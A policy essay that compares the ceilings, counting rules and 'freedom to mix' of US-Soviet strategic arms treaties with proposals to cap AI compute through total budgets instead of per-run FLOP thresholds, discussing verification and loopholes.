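# Total limits with freedom to mix in strategic arms treaties as a model for capping AI compute

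## What the treaties limited and why they are compared with compute limits

In strategic arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that each could use against the other's homeland. The two governments signed six main treaties between 1972 and 2010. Four took effect, and the last of those, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the talks began once the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States, and both sides wanted to reduce the cost and risk of the competition.

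Most of these agreements capped the total number of missiles and bombers, or of warheads. Within that total, and sometimes within lower limits on particular weapons, each country chose its own balance of land, sea and air forces. Arms controllers call this right "freedom to mix". Some people who work on AI policy now wonder whether governments could treat computing power the same way, by capping the total computation a country or company uses for AI instead of limiting each model it trains. That idea is far less developed than the treaties.

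### Launchers, missiles and warheads

The treaties covered three kinds of delivery vehicle. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is kept in an underground silo or on a large vehicle. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with intercontinental range that carries nuclear bombs or cruise missiles.

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or tube that holds and fires a missile, which is the rocket. The warhead is the nuclear explosive on top of the missile. It travels inside a reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped container that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle holds exactly one warhead, so inspectors can count warheads without seeing them by counting the reentry vehicles under a cover.

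One missile can carry several warheads, each in its own reentry vehicle. The missile's rocket stages lift a small manoeuvring platform, called a bus, above the atmosphere with all the reentry vehicles on board. The bus releases them one at a time, slightly changing its speed and direction between releases so that each falls towards a different target. This technology spread in the 1970s, and the number of warheads was no longer tied to the number of missiles. A country could respect a limit on launchers and still multiply its warheads, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did after their first agreement in 1972.

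New START had three ceilings for this reason: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Under the definitions in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a working silo that contains a missile with three reentry vehicles adds three to the warhead total, one to the total of deployed delivery vehicles and one to the total of launchers. If the crew moves the missile to a depot, the empty silo still counts toward the limit of 800. The missile and its warheads no longer count against any ceiling, although the owner must keep the missile at a declared facility and report where it is. A deployed nuclear bomber adds one to each total, however many weapons it can carry. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) puts the largest load at 16 to 20 weapons.

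### The six agreements

SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The numbers below apply to each side separately.

| Agreement and year of signature | What it capped | Headline numbers | Entry into force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs, with no limit on bombers or warheads | ICBM launchers: 1,054 (US), about 1,618 (USSR). SLBM launchers: up to 710 (US), 950 (USSR) | 1972 | Its five-year term ran out in 1977; both sides said they would go on observing it |
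| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers together, with sub-limits | 2,400, due to fall to 2,250 | Never | Both sides said they would respect it; the US dropped that commitment in 1986 |
| START I, 1991 | Delivery vehicles, attributed warheads and missile payload, with sub-limits | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads | 1994 | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Warheads, with a ban on ICBMs that carry more than one | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Never | Russia declared itself no longer bound in 2002 |
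| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Deployed strategic warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | 2003 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, deployed delivery vehicles, and all launchers and bombers | 1,550; 700; 800 | 2011 | Expired on 5 February 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 |

The treaties' warhead figures do not form a single falling series, because each treaty counted differently. Under START I, the Congressional Research Service explains, each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by an agreed number for that type of missile or bomber, instead of counting actual warheads. The Moscow Treaty contained no counting rule, so each government used its own definition of a deployed warhead. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. The Arms Control Association describes New START's limit of 1,550 as 74 percent below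 START I's 6,000, which is arithmetically correct, but the two figures measure different things. The real reduction was still large, since each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic forces before START I.

The freedom to mix also changed over time. SALT I only let a country replace some old ICBM launchers with launchers on submarines. START I set a total limit of 6,000 warheads and, within it, separate limits of 4,900 for all ballistic missiles, 1,540 for the heaviest ICBMs and 1,100 for mobile ones. The United States wanted these sub-limits to restrain the Soviet weapons it thought most dangerous in a crisis. The Moscow Treaty and New START had no such sub-limits.

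The parties verified compliance with the six treaties in different ways. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes two approaches. Under SALT I and the Moscow Treaty, each side monitored the other from a distance, with satellites and presumably spies. Under START I and New START, the two governments also declared the number, type and location of their weapons and let inspectors check the declarations.

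### Training runs and the thresholds that apply to them

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Training uses data to adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. A training run is one such process from start to finish. It consists of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

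Total FLOP, which measures how much computation someone has done, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine can do it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In one week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week or about 1,000 for a year, and in practice more, since chips rarely run at their rated speed. The year-long option would fit in a much smaller building.

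Regulators became interested in this number because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and secure it. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These are per-run thresholds, which trigger a limit or duty when a single training run exceeds a set number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend them only as a first filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look.

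### How splitting the work defeats a threshold

Suppose a law forbids any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company has enough chips to perform 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can carry out five runs of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Every run is legal, but together they use four times as much computation as the law allows in a single run.

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold is fairly hard to evade, because a developer who uses less computation will generally get a weaker model. That seems right for five unrelated models, but it fails when a developer can combine the computation from separate runs. A developer can stop one run and start another from the weights that the first produced, use one model to write training data for the next, or train a single model in several places at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this last method "compute structuring". The developer divides a run into smaller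 workloads, places them with different cloud providers and lets them exchange results from time to time. The exchanges can be rare. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little regular traffic for an outsider to notice.

Careful drafting closes part of the gap. The EU's rule adds together the computation behind one model, including pre-training (the main run), the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning. But a regulator can apply that rule only with evidence that the pieces belong to the same model, and no single cloud provider holds all of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. If distributed training undermines the first condition, the remedies it suggests include capping the memory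 of unmonitored clusters and setting a smaller maximum size for them. Reducing the maximum size would means monitoring many more sites and make the tracking more intrusive.

Companies also use compute for research outside large training runs. They run small experiments, prepare data and operate AI systems that help their own engineers, all of which can improve the next model. A per-run threshold does not cover this work, even when nobody is trying to evade the threshold. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a rule that no missile may carry more than three warheads, with no limit on the number of missiles.

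### A compute budget as the alternative

A compute budget caps the total computation of a given kind that a country or company may use in a period. With a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year for training, a company could carry out one run of that size, ten runs of 10²⁵ or a thousand of 10²³. Splitting a run into smaller ones does not avoid the limit, because they all count toward the same total. The company can choose which runs to use its allowance on, which resembles the treaties' freedom to mix.

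A total compute budget is harder to verify than a per-run threshold. To enforce a threshold, a regulator has to find the large runs. To enforce a budget, it also has to account for the small ones, or at least for every chip that could have performed them. The treaties limited what each side possessed, such as missiles, which an inspector can revisit later. A compute budget instead limits use over time, because a FLOP is over as soon as a chip has performed it. A cap on the number of chips would be closer to the treaties.

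### What the published proposals would limit

Most detailed proposals for international agreements set their limits on single runs or single clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four specify thresholds above which they would prohibit a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which would also monitor runs from 10²² FLOP. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The comparison has categories for training, post-training and speed, but none for the total computation one country or company performs in a year. Two proposals, including Scher's, would cap chip production, which limits the world's total supply rather than any one party's use.

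The framework that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2026 also includes a test of company size. According to The Decoder, its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and are large by a financial measure, one version of which starts at $500 million. Company size helps determine which developers the rules cover, but it doesn't limit how much compute they use.

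Proposals that start from a company's total compute are recent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that AI companies should have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because these limits are shares, a company that doubles its chips also doubles the compute it can use to make models more capable. An absolute maximum appears only in the document's list of design options.

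*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closest to describing the bookkeeping that a budget would need. Under its scheme, a company logs every workload in chip-hours and converts different chips into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent (the performance of one Nvidia H100). The company then publishes how it divides its compute between uses, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's illustration, research on capabilities falls from 66 percent of the company's compute to 20 percent. This scheme too regulates how the total is divided but does not set its size.

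The amount of installed compute may matter even while AI development is paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which installed compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Two years later it would need fewer than six, because it would have many more chips. The figures come from an invented scenario, not a real pair of countries, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. As chips accumulate, a country that breaks a rule on how they are used can catch up faster.

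Gan cites the strategic arms treaties as evidence that rivals can agree on terms they can check. Baker makes the more detailed comparison, but applies its lessons to rules on large training runs, not to an aggregate ceiling. Baker argues that in both fields inspectors would face well-resourced adversaries, have to protect secrets, and need to verify national inventories of equipment that also has peaceful uses. However, in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

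## Choosing what to count

A government that wants to limit a total has to decide what to add up, and that choice can change which side appears to be ahead. Smith (1969), in *NSSM-28 Report*, a secret study for the American officials preparing the first talks, compared the two arsenals in several ways. The countries had almost the same number of ICBM launchers, 1,054 American and about 1,050 Soviet. The United States had nearly three times as many warheads on its missiles and bombers, 4,206 against 1,505. But Soviet warheads were much larger on average, so the Soviet Union led in total explosive power, with 7,372 megatons against 5,826.

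### Why SALT I counted launchers

In 1967 and 1968 American diplomats told the Soviet government that they wanted to limit launchers rather than missiles, "for purposes of simplifying verification". They expected Moscow to refuse inspectors, so each side would have to rely on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Satellites are good at counting silos, because a silo takes months of digging and concrete work and cannot be moved afterwards. Missile submarines were also easy to count, because they are large and neither side had more than a few dozen.

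Smith's study found most of the alternatives harder to detect. US intelligence might not notice a mobile ICBM until the Soviet Union had deployed 100 to 300 of them. It would probably learn of Soviet work on separately aimed warheads, or MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), at least a year before they entered service on ICBMs, because the Soviets would have to flight-test them. But a missile with three warheads can sit under the same silo door as a missile with one, and the study concluded, "We could not detect the deployment of MIRVs, once they are developed."

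The SALT I agreement of 1972 followed this reasoning. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, neither side could build new ICBM silos, but either could add submarine tubes, up to a maximum, if it dismantled older launchers. Even a unit as simple as the launcher needed some interpretation. The Soviet allowance started from 740 submarine tubes, although the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put the number in operation in October 1972 at 516. Most of the other tubes were on unfinished submarines.

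SALT I did not count bombers, warheads or cruise missiles. It limited warheads only indirectly, by restricting missile size, since a bigger missile can carry more. The two governments agreed not to enlarge the dimensions of their ICBM silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)* records. This was a loose proxy because a missile 9 percent longer and 9 percent wider has almost 30 percent more volume, as Evans (2021) points out in *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START*. The two sides also promised not to replace light ICBMs with heavy ones, but they never agreed on a definition of "heavy". When the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-18, a very large missile, it was therefore hard to establish whether this broke the promise.

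### How warheads multiplied under the freeze

The table adds up the land-based and submarine-based missiles listed in *US - USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris, Arkin and Cochran, 1987), but leaves out bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,268 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,044 |
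| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,791 |

In 1969 each side had about one warhead per launcher. By 1980 the United States had more than four and the Soviet Union almost three. The Soviet figures are estimates that generally assume each missile carried as many warheads as it could, which probably makes them too high. The Pentagon published lower numbers, but they rose in a similar way. Its Soviet total, including bombers, went from 2,500 in mid-1972 to 6,000 at the start of 1980.

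### Did the limit cause the growth?

These numbers suggest that effort moves into whatever an agreement does not count. Smith's study had already warned that the more options an agreement left open to the Soviet Union, the greater the danger of a new threat. But the table can't show that the freeze caused the growth, and it almost certainly didn't on the American side.

The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, five years before it signed any limit on them. It began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968. Under the schedule in Smith's study, it would have completed 14 of 52 planned tests by June 1969. The first Minuteman III, an ICBM with three warheads, went on alert in August 1970 (Norris and Cochran, *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, 1997). The Poseidon submarine missile, which could carry ten,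 followed in 1971, according to the Naval Submarine League. More than two-fifths of the increase in American missile warheads between 1969 and 1980 had occurred by the end of 1972.

The later totals even match the plans of 1969. The Navy intended to convert 31 of its 41 missile submarines to Poseidon by fiscal year 1977. With 16 tubes each, those submarines would carry 496 missiles and, at ten warheads per missile, 4,960 warheads. The ten unconverted submarines would add 160 older missiles, each counted as one warhead in the statistics. That makes 5,120, the figure that Norris and colleagues give for 1978. The match is exact partly because they also assume ten warheads per Poseidon missile, but it still means that the Navy carried out its programme more or less as planned, regardless of SALT I.

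The programme seems to have influenced the choice of unit. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968, but the United States postponed them after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. An encyclopedia entry, *SALT Treaties*, argues that this year of delay allowed the United States to develop deployable MIRVs five years before the Soviet Union, and that the negotiators therefore left them unrestricted. According to Smith's study, some officials at the time thought a ban could be verified if both sides stopped flight tests soon enough. Others thought an agreement would be easier to reach after deployment, because everyone would then accept that warheads were too difficult to count. The tests continued, and the best chance of verifying a ban from a distance was lost.

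The United States officially justified its MIRVs as a way to overwhelm future Soviet missile defences. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the same day as SALT I, restricting each side to 200 interceptors. This limit removed much of the justification for MIRVs, but the American missile force still gained about 3,000 warheads over the next eight years.

The Soviet record looks more like displacement. The Soviet Union had been adding some 200 ICBM launchers a year during the talks. Its total peaked at 1,587 in 1973 and fell to 1,398 by 1980, while the number of warheads on its ICBMs rose from 1,587 to about 5,000. But Soviet engineers had been testing a missile with three warheads since August 1968, although the warheads could not be aimed separately, and they had an American programme to catch up with. Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have built just as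 many warheads and more launchers.

The evidence supports only a weaker rule, that a limit does not restrain what it leaves out and that work already under way on whatever is left out will continue. Even under this weaker rule, a limit fails if it leaves out the quantity that matters.

### Warheads and throw-weight

Counting warheads was harder because the same equipment could hold different numbers of them. During the SALT II talks, Evans writes, the United States had 450 Minuteman II missiles with one warhead each and 550 Minuteman IIIs with three, all in identical silos. Soviet negotiators feared that every silo might contain a Minuteman III. American analysts had the same problem with Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union had versions of the same missile with one warhead and with several. START I avoided the problem by assigning an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile.

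Counting each missile as an agreed number of warheads also ignores how much it can lift. Suppose two missiles each count as four warheads, but one can lift two tonnes and the other eight. They use up the same share of the limit, although the larger missile could carry much more powerful warheads, or have room for extra ones that its owner might add later. American officials had worried about this since the 1960s because Soviet missiles were generally larger. Smith's study warned that if the Soviet Union put accurate MIRVs on its heavy SS-9, it would have a weapon significantly better than either new American missile against hardened targets such as silos.

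START I therefore capped throw-weight, the useful payload a missile can lift, including the reentry vehicles, the bus and any decoys. Article II (State Department, *START Treaty*) gave each side seven years to cut the combined throw-weight of its deployed ICBMs and SLBMs to 3,600 metric tons. In the example above, the larger missile uses four times as much of this second limit as the smaller one. A country that deployed all 4,900 ballistic-missile warheads the treaty allowed would have an average of about 735 kilograms of payload for each, including its share of the bus. A country that kept some very large missiles had to make its others smaller or have fewer missiles overall.

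The treaty also used throw-weight to set a minimum warhead count for some new types of missile, so that a country could not build a large missile and declare only a few warheads for it. Because the treaty limited both the declared number of warheads and how much the missiles could physically carry, understating the number of warheads was less useful.

### A developer with 200,000 chips

The same choice arises for compute. A developer with 200,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100), has a total capacity of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so at full capacity the chips would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, other chips or repairs. If they average 40 percent of their rated speed, a share known as utilisation, the yearly total is about 2.5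 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A government could limit this developer in at least four units: the number of chips, their capacity, the computation they perform or the electricity they draw.

Chips are the closest equivalent to launchers, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC alone produces almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms make the specialised memory they need. A count could therefore begin at the factory, much as START I counted an ICBM once it left its production facility. Once chips leave the factory, they are harder to track than silos. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total.

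A chip count has the same weakness as SALT I. If the developer replaces every chip with one that is three times as fast, it still has 200,000 chips but can do three times as much work.

Limiting capacity, in FLOP per second, solves that problem. Inspectors count the chips of each type, multiply by that type's rated speed and add up the results, perhaps in H100-equivalents. The conversion is the difficult part. Most AI chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, so the parties have to agree on a number format. Rated speed also ignores memory and the connections between chips, which affect how well thousands of them can train one AI model together.

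Smith's study had a similar problem with warheads. A ten-megaton bomb destroys less than ten times the area that a one-megaton bomb does, so analysts converted both arsenals into "one-megaton equivalents". In those units, the Soviet lead in raw megatons became an American lead of 4,528 to 2,835. Two countries with different kinds of chips would have good reason to disagree about how to convert between them.

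Electrical power is the easiest of the four to observe from outside. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, so the example developer would need around 200. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably identify data centres above 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment, and electricity records reveal a heavy load that barely changes between day and night. But neither source shows what the machines are doing. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and their consumption is just as steady. A power limit also loosens with time, because newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity. Power would work better as a check on a limit set in another unit. If a company declares 10,000 H100s at a site that draws 50 megawatts, inspectors can ask what is using the other 40.

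The fourth unit, FLOP used over a period, comes closest to what a compute budget is meant to limit, but it is the hardest to observe. An inspector needs records of what the chips did and some way to test those records. Heim and Koessler argue that an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify a customer's usage without learning its secrets, but a developer that owns its data centres has no such party. They also acknowledge that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, although they think the details hardly matter when the largest runs grow fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a threshold used as a rough filter, but if a company intends to use its full budget, a 20 percent disagreement over measurement would decide whether it had broken the rules.

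A budget that covers only some uses of compute also lets a developer move work to the uses it leaves out. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent more compute. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a budget left out this later work, a developer would gain a lot of capability from uncounted compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for a whole run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these limits.

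The next table shows how the count in each unit changes when the example developer improves its position in three ways. It assumes the new chips draw as much power as the old ones.

| Unit | At the start | Chips three times as fast | Utilisation of 60% instead of 40% | Algorithms that need a third of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Capacity, FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
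| FLOP used in a year | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Power supply | about 200 MW | about 200 MW | about 200 MW | about 200 MW |
| Useful work, relative to the start | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

None of the four units accounts for improvements in algorithms, which may be the largest gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that recent data suggest a much faster rate. At a factor of three, a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve in three years what would require 27 times as much compute today. To keep capability constant, a government would have to cut the budget by two-thirds every year.

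One response is to count "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for the efficiency of the algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. It would also require a developer to reveal its best algorithms, or at least how good they are. The draft treaty instead restricts research on algorithms. Like the throw-weight cap, this second rule covers what the first unit misses, but inspectors can't physically measure ideas.

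### Limits on a stock and limits on a flow

A weapons ceiling limits how many weapons exist at any moment (a stock), while an annual compute budget limits how much computation is done during the year (a flow). Finished computation leaves behind only logs, electricity bills and perhaps a trained model, so enforcing a compute budget requires either continuous monitoring or records good enough to replace it. A country is in violation as soon as it has one missile too many, but compute use adds up over the year, so a developer that has used 90 percent of its annual budget by June is still in compliance.

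A budget that resets each January creates a loophole. Suppose the example developer has an annual budget of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which its chips would use up in 146 days at full speed. It could leave them idle until early August, run them until the end of December, and then use the whole of the next year's budget by late May. That would be 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months, without exceeding either year's limit. No developer gets full speed from its chips, so the real excess would be smaller. Applying the budget to any 12 consecutive months would prevent this.

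A stock of chips limits how much computation a developer can do. The developer's 200,000 chips cannot exceed 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, even at full speed. If the budget were that high, inspectors would only have to count chips. With a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁷, they would also have to confirm that average utilisation stayed at or below 40 percent, which is much more intrusive. Alternatively, the government could allow the developer only 80,000 chips, which cannot exceed 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would then only have to count chips, but at 40 percent utilisation the developer would get just 10²⁷ FLOP, 60 percent less than the budget allows.

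Dean and Larsen's scheme uses chip-hours, which are a compromise. The example developer has about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. An auditor could check which job occupied each chip without measuring how much computation it did, but the developer would then have a reason to get more computation out of every hour, as in the third column of the table.

Computation also accumulates, unlike missiles under a ceiling. A developer can train the same model for years, and it keeps every model it finishes. At 40 percent utilisation, the example developer would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in about four years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that even 16 H100s could reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 730 days, although it thinks such a long run might attract attention. An annual budget is therefore more like a limit on how many warheads a country may build each year than on how many it may have.

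## Setting the ceiling and deciding how freely it may be divided

Once the parties have agreed on a unit, they must decide how many each side may have and whether each may divide its total as it likes. American officials were arguing about how freely the total could be divided before the talks began. Smith's 1969 study considered a "freedom-to-mix" rule, under which either country could replace missiles in silos with missiles at sea, or the reverse, as long as the total stayed the same.

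The main argument for the rule was that it would help a country's nuclear force survive an attack. If enemy missiles became accurate enough to destroy fixed silos, the country could shift part of its force to submarines, which are hard to find. Supporters thought this option would also discourage the other side from building weapons to destroy silos.

Opponents thought the rule would be hard to verify. If a satellite photographed a new submarine, analysts could not tell whether it was an illegal addition or a legal replacement. If the Soviet Union called it a replacement, analysts would have to confirm that an equal number of old launchers were gone. The study suggested advance notice of each exchange, and perhaps inspections of the abandoned launchers. Opponents also predicted that each country would use the option because it feared the other would, and that military budgets would rise.

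The verification problem applies to any aggregate ceiling. One new silo proves a violation of a treaty that freezes the number of silos, but if the treaty caps only the total, someone has to count everything else before they can tell whether the new silo breaks the limit.

### A one-way exchange in SALT I

American military leaders disagreed about how much replacement to allow. Moorer (1971), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, told the defence secretary that the Chiefs wanted to cap the combined total of ICBMs and SLBMs. The Army and Air Force chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could then keep replacing ageing launchers with new ones. They preferred to stop all construction for up to two years. They thought the United States would need the freedom to mix if the two countries had no fuller agreement by then.

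SALT I let each country move launchers from land to sea but not back, because neither could build new silos. Under the text that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, a country that wanted more submarine launchers had to give up an equal number of pre-1964 ICBM launchers or launchers on older submarines. The United States could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710 by giving up 54 old launchers, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950 by giving up 210.

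The starting figure mattered as much as the ceiling because it determined how many old weapons the Soviet Union had to retire. The two sides bargained hard over it in Moscow in May 1972, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, an American record of the talks. Soviet negotiators wanted to start from 48 modern submarines with 16 tubes each, or 768 tubes, so that the Soviet Union would have to give up only 182 old launchers to reach the ceiling of 950. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, replied that the Americans believed there were only 41 to 43 such submarines.

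The two sides settled on 740 missile tubes, then argued about which old submarines that figure included. The Soviet side agreed to count missiles on its older nuclear-powered boats, which left about 70 missiles on diesel submarines. Kissinger proposed leaving these out unless the Soviet Union fitted the boats with modern missiles, which would then count towards the 950. SALT II later used a similar definition. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* counts all ballistic missile launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, and launchers for modern missiles on any submarine.

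SALT I set unequal ceilings. Kissinger defended the larger Soviet allowance as compensation for geography, since American submarines could use bases much closer to their patrol areas, but he warned that the inequality would be hard to explain to Congress.

### Equal totals at Vladivostok

In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal totals. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* limits each side to a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. No more than 1,320 of each side's missiles could carry MIRVs. Each side could choose its own mix within the 2,400, except that neither could build new launchers for land-based ICBMs, which continued SALT I's ban on new silos.

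The equal total suited two very different forces. When the two sides signed SALT II in 1979, the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 submarine tubes and 573 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers, 950 tubes and 156 bombers. If the negotiators had insisted on equality in each category, the United States would have had to scrap most of its bombers or let the Soviet Union build hundreds more. With a single total, they had to reconcile only the overall counts, 2,283 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union.

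In remarks published by the Ford Presidential Library (1974), Ford said the Vladivostok ceilings were well below the forces that each side would otherwise have built over ten years. But the American force was then about 250 below the ceiling, so it still had room to grow.

Ford had also wanted a sub-limit on the largest Soviet missiles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he offered to keep missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometres off American bombers if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. Brezhnev objected that this would violate the principle of equal security, and the final terms contain no such limit. The Soviet Union had more than 1,320 silos, so it could have put all its multiple-warhead missiles on land.

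### Why the mix matters in a crisis

American officials worried about silo-based missiles with several warheads because such missiles make it tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, ten on each of 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. The attacker can destroy all 100 silos with the 200 warheads on 20 of its missiles and still have 800 warheads left. Each side also knows it could lose its whole force this way, so in a crisis it has a reason to launch first.

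Now suppose each side puts its 1,000 warheads on 1,000 missiles in separate silos. An attacker would need 2,000 warheads to destroy them all and has only half that number. If the warheads are on submarines at sea, the attacker may not know where to aim. The danger of a first strike differs greatly between these cases, although the total is the same. A treaty that caps the total without restricting the mix permits all of these forces.

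This example ignores that missiles sometimes fail and that a country under attack may launch before the enemy warheads arrive. It also leaves out the submarines and bombers that could retaliate after the silos were destroyed. According to calculations in Smith's study, American bombers alone could still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population.

### SALT II's limits inside limits

SALT II kept the equal total of 2,400, due to fall to 2,250, and set three nested limits within it. No more than 1,320 could be multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those, no more than 1,200 could be multiple-warhead missiles, and of those, no more than 820 could be ICBMs.

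A country that wanted as many multiple-warhead ICBMs as possible could have 820 of them, along with 380 multiple-warhead missiles on submarines and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. That would leave 930 places for single-warhead missiles and other bombers. A country that preferred submarines could put all 1,200 of its multiple-warhead missiles at sea. Like SALT I, the scheme gave more freedom to move weapons from land to sea than from sea to land.

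The sub-limit of 820 multiple-warhead ICBMs was generous. The Soviet Union had 608 in 1979, so it could have added 212 more. The limit would have stopped growth beyond that, but it did not require the Soviet Union to remove any of the missiles that worried the Americans.

### Freedom at sea and limits on land

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records an argument during the START I talks over how freely each side could divide its warheads between land-based missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs). The argument was between the American negotiator Paul Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff. The two sides had roughly agreed on a limit for ballistic-missile warheads, with the Americans at 4,800 and the Soviets at 5,100. The draft also set a sub-limit of 3,300 warheads for each type of missile. Nitze wanted to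 remove the sub-limit for SLBMs, "so that there would be freedom to mix", but keep it for ICBMs.

Akhromeyev said the Soviet Union would not exceed 3,300 ICBM warheads anyway, but he objected that a sub-limit on ICBMs with none on SLBMs was unequal. Nitze replied that the same limit would apply to both countries. Akhromeyev considered this equality only in a legal sense. The Soviet Union relied on ICBMs much more than the United States did, so he thought accepting a sub-limit on them alone would in practice be a Soviet concession. If the Americans would not accept both sub-limits, he preferred to drop the one on ICBMs.

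I think Akhromeyev had the better of this argument.

The throw-weight limit had the same feature. The Soviet Union would halve its total, and the resulting level would become a ceiling for both countries, although only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet it.

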